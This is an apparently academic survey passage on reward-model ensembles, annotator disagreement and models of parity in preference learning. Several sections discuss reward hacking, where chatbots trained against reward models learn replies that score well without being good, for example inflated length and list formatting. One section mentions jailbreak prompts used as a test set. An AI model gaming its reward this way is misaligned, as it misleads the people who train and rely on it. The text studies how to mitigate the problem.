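Developers mostly use ensembles to reduce reward hacking, in which a chatbot learns to produce replies that score well without being good. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) combines the members' scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The mean offers little protection if one member greatly overrates a reply, whereas the minimum works as long as at least one member does not overrate it.

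The members' scores need a common baseline before their minimum or variance means anything. Bradley-Terry training doesn't set one, so one member might add 3 points to every reply to a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid the problem with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. When looking for parity, comparing the members' score gaps between two replies is simpler, because a constant offset cancels out.

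All three rules return one number per reply, so any information about parity must be in the individual members' scores.

### Why members disagree

Disagreement among ensemble members would mark parity only if the members differed because people's values leave the ranking open, kept differing as the data grew, and differed on exactly the pairs that are on a par.

The experiments point to other causes. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models for summaries, at the largest size used for their ensembles, predicted an average of 71.4% of held-out human choices correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. No one's values had changed between the two models, but the human comparisons didn't determine how to score unfamiliar outputs, so those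 scores depended on the seeds.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report wide disagreement between ten reward models trained on the same data. The models are separate heads on a single network. The researchers first trained the network with one head on about 50,000 preference pairs, then added nine more heads, froze the network, and trained the heads for half a pass through the data.

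They tested the heads on four sets of pairs, covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. In every set, the variance of the ten scores for the preferred reply averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of over 2 points. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reply with a 2-point lead wins 88% of the time. The score gap between the preferred and rejected replies also varied substantially across heads, so constant offsets do not explain the spread.

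Banerjee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to limited data and the randomness of training. The starting values probably matter most, because all ten heads train on the same examples at the same time and little else can make them differ. Each head is also a logistic regression on fixed inputs, which normally has a single best solution, so with enough training the ten should reach the same score gaps.

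How often the heads reverse a ranking depends on the average gap as well as the variances. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2 points across heads, fewer than 1% of heads would reverse a pair with an average gap of 5 points, but about 31% would reverse a pair with an average gap of 1 point.

Treating the spread as error worked well in practice. Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with a variance penalty and 80 times without. The penalty reduced the estimated risk that training would make the model worse, as judged by a larger reward model, from 29% to 5%.

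Theoretical work often assumes that the spread in the members' scores is error. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that a chatbot trained on the average of n reward models approaches the best achievable result, and that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They assume that the reward models are independent and that their scores are correct on average. If two replies are on a par, there are no single correct scores for the models' scores to average to.

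*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the members of an ensemble as rival hypotheses and gives more weight to those that fit held-out data better. Its reward models estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will lead to the right answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, Bayes' rule favours a member that predicted 75% over one that predicted 50% by about 8 to 1. This weighting makes sense because a partial solution has a real success rate. If the members were permissible orderings, the same procedure would give less weight to some rankings the person accepts, only because the person acts on them less often.

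### What more data would do

Gleave and Irving use disagreement between ensemble members to estimate the kind of uncertainty that more data can reduce. To see what happens as this uncertainty shrinks, suppose each member scores a poem reply by a weighted sum of its frankness and kindness. The members train on equal numbers of choices for each pair of A, A+ and B, from the same raters as in the earlier examples.

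The best-fitting scores, given earlier, put B 0.6 points and A+ 1.4 points above A. An ensemble member must multiply frankness by about 2.84 and kindness by about 2.96 to produce these scores, giving frankness a weight of 0.49. With 1,000 answers for each pair and Gleave and Irving's resampling, the members' weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.001 around that value. Every member would rank A+ first, B second and A last.

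Training pulls each ensemble member towards the one weight that best fits all the answers, so the members do not spread out over the range from 0.3 to 0.7. A Bayesian posterior concentrates in the same way. Fixed random priors do not prevent this, because their effect fades wherever there are plenty of data.

### Disagreement and parity come apart

Some evidence links differences between ensemble members to cases that people disagree about. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) uses an ensemble to recognise facial expressions, and measures how unsure the members are individually and how much they differ from one another. Disagreement between human annotators had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the members' individual uncertainty and 0.59 with the differences between them, so the differences help to identify faces that people disagree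 about. But the differences were also large for images unlike the training data, whereas ambiguous faces mainly made the individual members unsure.

Forced choices between options on a par should produce a similar pattern. If the data contain only choices between A and B, well-trained members will all give A about a 50% chance of being chosen, so each prediction will be uncertain but the predictions will hardly differ across members.

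Disagreement among an ensemble's reward models only weakly predicts their errors. Gleave and Irving trained a model on all their human comparisons of summaries and used it as an artificial annotator whose choice probabilities they knew exactly. They then trained ensembles on some of its answers. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement about a pair of summaries and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. In a separate test with human answers, labelling the comparisons the members disagreed about most worked no better than labelling comparisons chosen at random.

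Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by comparing ensembles of five reward models. They had each ensemble choose among candidate summaries and measured how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the original model's output. The rate was 90% for ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model, and 85.3% for a single reward model.

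Separate pretraining did not remove the errors shared by all the members. After training on an ensemble's scores, a chatbot gave about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic about ensembles, but they trained on artificial labels, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human ones. Researchers have since looked for ways to get diversity with less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA adapters (small trainable add-ons to the shared network) protected against reward hacking better than separate heads did.

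Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much error disagreement can reveal. They treat each member's score as the true quality plus an error. If there are J members, each error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J,

expected disagreement = σ² × (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J.

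The two parts add up to σ². The first part remains in the ensemble's score after averaging and does not show up as disagreement. In an audit of models from three families, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. At that figure, the average error has 1/1.5, or two-thirds, of a typical judge's error variance, and only the remaining third shows up as disagreement. The true figure may be higher than 1.5, because the audit measured errors against another learned judge, and random error in that judge looks like an error shared by all the others.

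Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If every member overrates lists by 2 points, the scores are the same as if lists were 2 points better. Similarly, if two replies were on a par but every member ranked the same one higher, the result would look just like a correct ranking.

Changing how the scores are combined helps little. In another test, Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school maths problems. Averaging the judges' scores led to a correct answer for 10% of the problems. Taking the minimum score, penalising disagreement and weighting by error correlations each led to 10.8%, a difference within the margin of error. The test was small, and the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

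### Members with different weights

The strongest case for ensembles is for those whose members do not learn their trade-offs from comparisons. Wang (2025) proposes such an ensemble in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, a paper for the 2026 FAccT conference. The designer gives each member a different weighting of the same objectives, and each weighting represents a permissible trade-off. The system then applies a unanimity rule instead of averaging. If all the members rank A above B, the system prefers A. If all of them score the options equally, it is indifferent. If they conflict, it classifies the choice as hard.

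Wang takes the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare permissible orderings to the members of a jury. For the poem replies, a jury of two is enough to classify every pair correctly:

| Reply | Score at a weight of 0.3 | Score at a weight of 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (8, 3) | 4.50 | 6.50 |
| A+ (8.5, 3) | 4.65 | 6.85 |
| B (3, 8) | 6.50 | 4.50 |
| (9, 6) | 6.90 | 8.10 |

The two members rank A and B differently, and still do when A+ replaces A. Both rank A+ above A and (9, 6) above all the others. This ensemble meets all three conditions for disagreement to mark parity: its members differ because the person's values permit both weights, no training makes them converge, and they disagree on exactly the pairs that are on a par.

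*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that differences in criteria are informative. It compares a content-moderation model's confidence in a single answer with the spread of its answers to several different questions, and finds that the spread captures disagreement between people that the confidence misses. However, people can disagree about a post without any of them finding the options on a par.

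Wang's proposal is conceptual and does not explain how to find the weights. With weights of 0.2 and 0.7, the members would wrongly disagree over (9, 6) and B. With weights of 0.48 and 0.7, they would wrongly agree that A+ is better than B. Choice data may not determine the range of weights because, as Wang also notes, a recorded choice looks the same whether the person preferred the option or picked it arbitrarily.

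The members' scores also do not show whether the weights are all permissible or are candidates for a single correct weight. Wang contrasts the proposal with robust optimisation, a method for making decisions when the correct weight is unknown but lies within some range. A designer who believed that either 0.3 or 0.7 was correct could build the same two members, and they would conflict over the same pairs. The ensemble represents parity only because its designer already regards both weights as permissible.

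### Two checks on an existing ensemble

Someone who already has a trained ensemble can check whether its disagreement behaves like parity. None of these ensemble studies reports doing so.

**Does the disagreement shrink as the data grow?** The researcher trains the ensemble on increasingly large portions of the data and, for each test pair, measures the variance of the members' score gaps. Sampling error should fall in proportion to the number of comparisons n, so a reasonable model is

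variance = floor + c/n.

Suppose the variance is 4.0 with 25,000 comparisons and 2.5 with 50,000. The second term, which is the learner's uncertainty, halves when the data doubles, so it must have fallen from 3.0 to 1.5. The remaining 1.0 does not shrink with more data.

Incomplete training could produce the floor even without parity, and it probably explains the spread between Banerjee and colleagues' heads. The floor could also come from a lack of relevant comparisons, which more of the same data would not supply. To rule out both causes, the researcher would need to train for longer and add comparisons similar to the disputed pair.

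Counting reversed rankings would mislead here, as it was misleading for a posterior. If the best-fitting scores for two replies are equal, two ensemble members trained on resampled data will rank a third of such pairs in opposite orders on average, however large the dataset.

The researcher picks a pair of replies that the ensemble members rank differently, slightly improves one reply, and confirms that every member ranks the improved version above the original. The researcher then checks whether the members still disagree about whether the improved reply is better than the other reply in the pair.

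An ordinary noisy ensemble can pass this check. Suppose the members' score gaps between A and B are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, and every member scores A+ higher than A by 0.25 points and the frankest version, (10, 3), higher than A by 1 point. The table compares this ensemble with one whose members' weights are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. The last column assumes 16 times as much data, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 if all the spread is sampling error.

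| Reply compared with B | Members ranking B higher: weights from 0.3 to 0.7 | Noisy ensemble | Noisy ensemble, 16 times the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A+ | 44% | 45% | 31% |
| (10, 3) | 29% | 31% | 2% |

On the smaller dataset, the noisy ensemble closely matches the ensemble built from permissible weights. The two become easy to tell apart only as the dataset grows, so the researcher should repeat the small-improvement check at each dataset size.

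If the members failed the checks, that would show that their disagreement was mostly error. A and B could still be on a par, because the members that settled on a weight of 0.49 would also fail, even though the raters may regard every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 as permissible.

Passing both would show that the members make stable but different trade-offs. These could still be accidents of pretraining, such as one member scoring long answers higher and another scoring lists higher. To find out whether the trade-offs are permissible, the researcher would have to show people the members' conflicting rankings and ask whether they could accept each one.

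## Models of disagreement among annotators

Annotators usually disagree for reasons, whereas reward models in an ensemble often disagree because of chance differences in training. If annotators split over two replies, a learner can try to infer the rankings behind their answers and treat these as candidates for the permissible set. Preference datasets often make this difficult by pooling everyone's answers, which records the split but not who chose which reply.

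### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is an imagined chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If the data do not record income, the reward model learns to give information about the grant a low score for everyone. Hidden context also includes the instructions an annotator received, the day of the week and carelessness.

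Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally common. Without regularisation, training reaches its optimum when each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher Bradley-Terry score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores must rank the options in the same order as their actual average win rates.

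They give a small case in which this order is surprising:

| Option | Score in 60% of contexts | Score in the next 30% | Score in the last 10% | Average score | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Option a has the highest average score and beats each of the others 60% of the time. Training nevertheless puts b on top, because b beats c 90% of the time. (The Borda counts in the table include an even split of each option with itself.)

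Borda count also explains why the earlier Bradley-Terry fit put B above A, although raters split evenly between them. A lost to A+ 95% of the time and B only 55%, so B had the higher average win rate. If the third reply had instead been a slightly worse version of A, such as (7.5, 3), A would have beaten it 95% of the time and B only 56%, and training would have put A above B. So when two replies are on a par, either can score higher, depending on what else is in the data.

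In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) found the same sensitivity with opinion polls. They estimated how much different political groups liked each answer to 1,519 survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top-ranked answer for 136.

Anonymous comparisons do not determine the average score either. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an option a that is worth 0 to everyone and an option b that is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half. If b were instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, its average would fall from 1 to −1, but people would make the same choices.

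### A distribution of scores for each reply

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each option a probability distribution over scores. In the simpler of two versions, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each reply and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Training penalises unlikely picks in the same way as for Bradley-Terry scores. The spread represents hidden context and not a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as the dataset grows. In this respect the method is closer to a permissible set than a posterior over single scores is.

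Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on a dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The model had no labels showing which question the annotators were answering, but the lower r² for the combined data indicated that some information was missing.

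The spread also helped identify safer replies. On a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. The second version of the method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores, did so only 13% of the time when the researchers ranked replies by the bottom hundredth of each distribution. This caution suits replies that are helpful but dangerous. With the poem replies, it would favour the lukewarm C, like the variance penalties discussed earlier.

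Carelessness also lowers r², so a low r² does not indicate parity. The method also has trouble representing two replies as on a par, since its formula treats their scores as independent.

With only A, A+ and B, the model can still fit the raters' choices, but it oddly attributes the whole conflict to B. A+ beats A 95% of the time, so the scores of these two must vary little compared with the gap between their means. A+ beats B only 55% of the time, so B's score must vary more than ten times as much as theirs.

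B+ = (3, 8.5) is a slightly kinder version of B. It beats B 95% of the time but A only 55% of the time, so by the same reasoning A's score must vary more than ten times as much as B's. The two conclusions contradict each other, so no choice of means and standard deviations fits all four replies. Rabinowicz uses the same pattern of two options and their slight improvements to argue against Gert's proposal that each option has a separate range of permissible values. If the ranges make A+ better than A and B+ better than B, they also make A+ better than B or B+ better than A.

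### Pairwise-calibrated reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid this problem by learning several complete reward functions, each with a share of the total. Their condition, pairwise calibration, is that for every pair of replies,

share of reward functions that rank x above y = share of annotators who prefer x to y.

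They measure the error, ε, by squaring the difference between the two sides and averaging over pairs.

Suppose the annotators' weights on frankness are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and nobody makes mistakes. Then 50% prefer A to B, all prefer A+ to A, and 56% prefer A+ to B. Three reward functions reproduce these figures almost exactly: one with a weight of 0.4 and a share of 44%, one with a weight of 0.49 and a share of 6%, and one with a weight of 0.6 and a share of 50%. A set with only the weights 0.4 and 0.6, in equal shares, would be off by six percentage points on A+ versus B and right about the other pairs, so ε would be about 0.0012.

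Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for someone who knows every split exactly. Halpern and colleagues prove, however, that the number of reward functions required for an error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Their practical method builds the set one member at a time:

1. Train a reward model to predict the share of annotators who preferred each reply.
2. For every pair, subtract the set's current share from the observed share.
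3. Train another reward model to predict these differences.
4. Add it to the set, readjust everyone's share to reduce the error, and return to step 2.

They tried this on four datasets with up to eight reward models, all built on an 8-billion-parameter language model. In many cases, two to four reward models together had a lower error on new prompts than any single reward function could achieve by always picking one reply as the winner. The gains tapered off at around six. This benchmark is modest, because a Bradley-Terry model, which predicts percentages, can also beat it. The reward models did rank new replies differently from one another.

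The observed shares are rough estimates because few people annotated each pair. In the three datasets with human annotators, the average number of annotators per pair ranged from 3.5 to 7.6. Even if a population is evenly divided, four people drawn from it will all agree about one time in eight.

Calibration also preserves annotators' mistakes. If one answer in ten is random, 5% of annotators pick A over A+. A perfectly calibrated set must then give a 5% share to reward functions that rank A higher, although no permissible weight ranks it higher. Halpern and colleagues prove that one can remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with randomly chosen annotators without losing much calibration. This might remove the mistaken rankings, but it could equally remove a permissible ranking that few people hold.

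A calibrated set need not contain anyone's actual ranking. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same pairwise shares, and they aim only to find one that fits. For the same reason, the set may mispredict what people would pick from three or more replies.

### Finding groups of annotators

A more ambitious approach is to assume that the annotators belong to a few groups, each with its own scores, and try to recover the groups from their pooled answers. The usual tool is a mixture of Plackett-Luce models. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by selecting the top option with a probability that depends on the scores, then selecting the next from those that remain, and so on.

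*MoPLEx* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with the two orderings of Fishburn's consistent chooser, each held by one of two equal groups of people. One group ranks four replies abcd and the other ranks them badc. Their pairwise answers look the same as those from two groups that hold abdc and bacd. When one person drew a new ordering for each choice, this ambiguity remained even with larger menus. When each person has a fixed ordering, longer rankings remove it, because a ranking of all four replies shows whether someone who prefers a to b also prefers c to d.

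How long the rankings must be depends on the number of groups. If people rank m options at a time and there are k groups, the mixture is not identifiable when

m ≤ 2k − 1.

Two groups therefore require rankings of at least four options, and three groups require at least six. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves a more general limit that also covers people who report only their top few options. In a synthetic experiment for *MoPLEx*, a small language model trained on pairwise comparisons did no better than random guessing with three or four groups, but it found the true groups when trained on longer rankings.

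These theorems show only that some mixtures are ambiguous. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) proves that a mixture of two Plackett-Luce models over four or more options is generically identifiable. Except at exceptional parameter values, no other mixture makes the same predictions, aside from swapping the names of the two groups. But a learner rarely knows in advance that there are exactly two groups. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) warns against reading too much into the fitted parameters, and the warning applies to parity. A well-fitting group with a weight of 0.4 on frankness does not show that anybody uses that weight.

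### Recording who gave which answer

Anonymous data do not record which answers came from the same person, and that information would be enough to separate the two mixtures in Fishburn's example. Shirali and colleagues work out how much this information helps. They assume several types of user, each with its own reward function, and aim to train one chatbot on the average of those functions. They prove that anonymous answers do not determine the ranking by average reward. For a broad class of estimators that includes most practical ones, anonymous answers also do not determine how much the types differ about a pair.

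Two answers from each person are enough to estimate that difference. Let p be the share of all answers that favour A over B, and let J be the chance that one person, asked twice, picks A both times. The variance between people in their chance of picking A is then

J − p².

If everybody flips a coin, J is 0.25, p is 0.5 and the variance is zero. If half the people always pick A and half always pick B, J is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. The researchers train a model to predict J from pairs of different questions that the same person answered, so they do not have to repeat every question. Dividing the variance by the squared slope of the Bradley-Terry curve gives an approximate variance in reward.

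If every type of annotator compares every pair, a learner can find exactly the policy that maximizes the average reward. Suppose there are two types, and one puts A 2 points ahead while the other puts B 1 point ahead. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds that both pick A instead of both picking B are e² × e⁻¹ = e¹. The exponent is the sum of the two gaps, 2 − 1, so the learner can halve it to get the average gap, 0.5, using only the unanimous answers.

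Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of annotators, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on unanimous answers agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. They also prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model, and reliably finds the best policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree.

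These comparisons matter for parity, so ignoring them is a mistake. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each annotator type and then averaging them. Training separate models keeps the comparisons but requires more resources. A learner looking for permissible orderings would stop before averaging.

### Three populations that split evenly

Suppose anonymous forced choices between A and B split 50/50, and consider three populations that could have produced them:

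- In the divided population, half the people use a weight of 0.4 and always pick B, and half use 0.6 and always pick A.
- In the parity population, everyone accepts all weights from 0.3 to 0.7 and flips a coin between any two replies that are on a par.
- In the indifferent population, everyone uses a weight of 0.5 and flips a coin only when two replies tie.

Assume for the moment that nobody makes mistakes and that people forget their earlier answers.

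| Observation | Divided | Parity | Indifferent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Same person gives the same answer about A and B twice | always | 50% | 50% |
| A+ over A | always | always | always |
| A+ over B | 50% | 50% | always |
| Same person gives the same answer about A+ and B twice | always | 50% | always |

Repeating the question about A and B identifies the divided population, and improving A identifies the indifferent one. Neither observation alone identifies the parity population, but the last row does, because only that population answers inconsistently about the improved reply.

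The table is less clear but still useful when some answers are random. If one answer in ten is random, people in the divided population repeat their answer about A and B 90.5% of the time. On average, about eighteen of twenty people would repeat their answer, compared with ten if everyone flipped a coin.

Mixed populations are harder to tell apart. If half the people flip coins, a quarter always pick A and a quarter always pick B, the variance J − p² is 0.125. It is also 0.125 if everyone has a favourite, with half favouring each reply, and picks it about 85% of the time. Two answers per person cannot separate these cases, but a longer series would show whether anyone's choices were close to 50/50.

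A population of people who find A and B on a par can also look divided, because each person may pick one option once and then stick to it, out of habit or from the kind of commitment that Chang describes. Conversely, a divided population with weights of 0.49 and 0.51 would unanimously prefer A+ to B, just as an indifferent population would, and only repeating the question about A and B would reveal the division.

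*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) similarly models each forced choice as coming from one of three responses: a preference for one option, a preference for the other, or a preference for neither, in which case the annotator must still pick one. It compares anonymous answers, repeated answers from the same annotator, and answers with an option to abstain. It proves that binary answers alone cannot support decisions that depend on what a disagreement means. It also cautions that lasting disagreement need not reflect legitimate differences in values, which is the main difficulty with inferring parity from a divided population.

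### From disagreement to parity

Nobody in the divided population regards A and B as on a par, but the two replies may be on a par all the same. The argument would run as follows:

1. Stability: the annotators' answers express stable preferences.
2. Permissibility: each of those preferences is permissible.
3. Coverage: the sample includes every permissible preference.

If all three premises hold, the orderings in the population are the permissible set. Stability and permissibility are enough to show that a particular pair is on a par, because that takes only one permissible preference in each direction. When all the annotators prefer one reply, the learner needs coverage to conclude that the reply is better.

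#### Stability

Some disagreement among annotators is only error. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for separating error from genuine variation, using a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label, producing 1,933 explanations. In a second round, they judged whether each label and explanation was valid, making four judgements per explanation and 7,732 in total. A label given for an invalid reason counts as an error, and different labels with valid reasons count as genuine variation.

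*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reanalyses these data. The annotators made their second judgements two months after the first, under blinded conditions. Researchers can therefore compare each annotator's judgements across rounds as well as with those of other annotators, and separate an item's difficulty from lasting differences between annotators.

The procedure could be useful for the poem replies. Annotators would explain their picks and later judge everybody's explanations, including their own. Someone who rejected their own earlier reason probably made a mistake. Someone who picked A but accepted the reasons for picking B would show that they see some merit in B, which repeating the choice would not reveal. This would not prove parity, since a person can agree that kindness counts in B's favour and still think A is better overall.

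A stranger consequence of the stability premise is that the argument lets us infer parity only from people who favour one option. People in the parity population pick arbitrarily, so their answers do not express preferences and the argument does not apply to them.

#### Permissibility

A survey can show that a preference is common, but permissibility is a normative matter, and a common preference may be mistaken. Suppose a third of the annotators care so much about sparing the poet's feelings that they give frankness a weight of 0.1. They score B at 7.5 and (9, 6) at 6.3, so they prefer B, although (9, 6) is better at every permissible weight. The learner's data would then contain a stable disagreement about the pair, even though the two options are not on a par.

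*Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts the reasons for disagreement into categories, based on 100 randomly chosen contested comparisons from each of two datasets. Annotators differed over how long a reply should be, how to format it, which of two creative answers they preferred, whether a chatbot should refuse a request, and which of two refusals was better. Disagreements over length and taste plausibly involve no mistake, but when annotators disagree over whether a request is dangerous, some of them may be wrong.

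Annotators may also disagree because they are answering different questions. Rabinowicz defines permissible preferences relative to a covering consideration, such as how good someone is as an artist. The dataset that combined helpfulness and harmlessness has no single covering consideration. If one group were told to judge the poem replies only for frankness and another only for kindness, each group would give one quality a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. The groups would disagree about (9, 6) and B because of their instructions, even if everyone in both groups thought (9, 6) was the better reply overall.

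Gert gives a reason to accept the premise in more favourable conditions. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Gert observes that we rarely think our preferences are the only rational ones. Two people with the same information, the same precise standards and the same interest in the value at stake may still make different but equally rational choices. A learner could therefore use only annotators who understand the poet's situation, read both replies carefully and judge them by the same standard, and count whatever disagreement remains as permissible. This seems a sensible default, but it goes further than Gert, who claims only that such people can differ without error, not that they have done so in a particular case.

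The idea that people can permissibly prefer either of two options on a par also faces a problem. Rossi (2017), in *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations*, examines the objection that preferring one thing to another involves judging it better. If that is right and A and B are on a par, everyone in the divided population has made a false judgement. It is hard to see how a preference that includes a false judgement could be permissible, and the argument needs people on both sides to be free of error.

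Rabinowicz credits the objection to Andrew Reisner and Sarah Stroud and has offered several replies. One is that people can settle on a weight while recognising that it is optional. Someone who uses 0.6 finds the reasons for A stronger, but can still deny that A is better because they know that 0.4 would have been just as legitimate. In *Value Relations Revisited*, Rabinowicz (2012) instead changes the account of preference. To prefer A to B is to favour A more than B, where favouring is an attitude to one thing at a time and involves no comparison.

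Rossi argues that Rabinowicz's replies fail and suggests instead defining parity by opposite preferences that are only relatively permissible. The defence relies on the difference between a sufficient reason for a preference and a decisive one. On a natural reading, the reasons for A can be strong enough to justify preferring it but not strong enough to rule out preferring B.

The dispute matters to a learner because the divided population could contain two kinds of people. Some think the other half is mistaken, while others merely lean one way and would accept the opposite preference as reasonable. Their choices don't show which kind they are, even when repeated many times. People who merely lean provide better evidence of parity, since their own view of the pair is consistent with it. If all the annotators think the other side is mistaken, the learner needs an independent reason to believe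 that none of them is right.

#### Coverage

A permissible preference may be missing from a sample because it is rare. If 2% of people hold it, a sample of 100 will miss it 13% of the time, and four annotators will miss it 92% of the time. It may also be missing because nobody holds it. Suppose everyone in a community grew up with blunt critics and uses a weight between 0.55 and 0.7. They would all prefer A to B, however often they were asked. A learner would conclude that A is better, although a weight of 0.4 is equally permissible.

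Mistaken preferences, which are failures of permissibility, add orderings that do not belong in the learned set and can make the learner miss that one reply is better than another. If coverage fails because some permissible preferences are missing, the set leaves out orderings that belong, and one reply can look better when the two are on a par. Recruiting a wider range of annotators improves coverage but may worsen failures of permissibility, because it brings in unusual mistakes along with unusual but permissible views.

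## Letting people say that they cannot rank two options

A rater who considers two replies on a par cannot answer a forced choice accurately. The methods so far mostly try to infer afterwards what such a rater meant. It may be easier to ask raters directly by adding "equal" and "cannot rank" to the permitted answers. A learner then needs a model of when people give each of the four answers, and some reason to think that people choose "cannot rank" because of the two options and not because of the task of answering.

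### Room for ties only

The statistician Roger Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1970. If A's score is g points above B's, the probabilities are

P(A over B) = exp(g/2) / D,

P(B over A) = exp(−g/2) / D,

P(equal) = ν / D,

where D = exp(g/2) + exp(−g/2) + ν. The number ν measures how readily the person calls two options equal, and setting it to zero gives the Bradley-Terry model back. Ties are most likely when the scores are level and become rarer as the gap grows.

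A rater whose only alternative to picking a winner is "equal" may well use it for replies that are on a par. Suppose someone says "equal" 90% of the time for the blunt A = (8, 3) and the evasive B = (3, 8), and just as often for the improved A+ = (8.5, 3) and B, but picks A+ over A 95% of the time. Davidson's model can fit the comparison of A and B only if their scores are equal and ν is 18. To fit the comparison of A+ and A as well, it has to score A+ 11.7 points above A. It then predicts that A+ beats B 95% of the time and that the rater calls them equal only 5% of the time, instead of 90%. Allowing "equal" as an answer doesn't help here because the model makes the chance of a tie depend only on the gap between two scores.

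### A model with four answers

Drago and colleagues add "cannot rank" to Davidson's three answers and use it to learn several utilities at once. They first describe what a model of the four answers should predict in extreme cases. If one option is far better on every objective, the person should most often prefer it, whichever position it is in. If the options match on every objective, the most common answer should be "equal". If each option is far better than the other on some objective, the most common answer should be "cannot rank".

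Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model meets these requirements by giving each answer a score. Take the difference between the first and second option on each of d objectives, and let s be the standard deviation of those differences. The scores are:

| Answer | Score |
| --- | --- |
| First | half the sum of the differences |
| Second | minus half the sum of the differences |
| Equal | α |
| Cannot rank | γ × √d × s + β |

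The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. α and β are the person's general readiness to say "equal" and "cannot rank", and γ is their sensitivity to conflict. The value of s is zero when one option is ahead by the same amount on every objective, and large when gains on some objectives come with losses on others. With a single objective, s is always zero. If β is also set to minus infinity, nobody ever says "cannot rank", and the model becomes Davidson's model with ν = exp(α).

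For the poem replies, let the two objectives be frankness and kindness, with γ = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0. The differences between A and B are 5 and −5, so their sum is 0 and s is 5. The first two answers each score 0, "equal" scores 0.5, and "cannot rank" scores 0.5 × 1.414 × 5 = 3.54. The exponentials are 1, 1, 1.65 and 34.3, which gives "cannot rank" a probability of 34.3 / 38.0, or 90.4%. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

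| First reply and second reply | First | Second | Equal | Cannot rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.3% | 90.4% |
| A+ and B | 2.9% | 1.7% | 3.7% | 91.7% |
| (10, 3) and B | 3.7% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 93.6% |
| (9, 6) and B | 28.3% | 0.5% | 6.3% | 64.8% |
| A+ and A | 26.2% | 15.9% | 33.6% | 24.3% |

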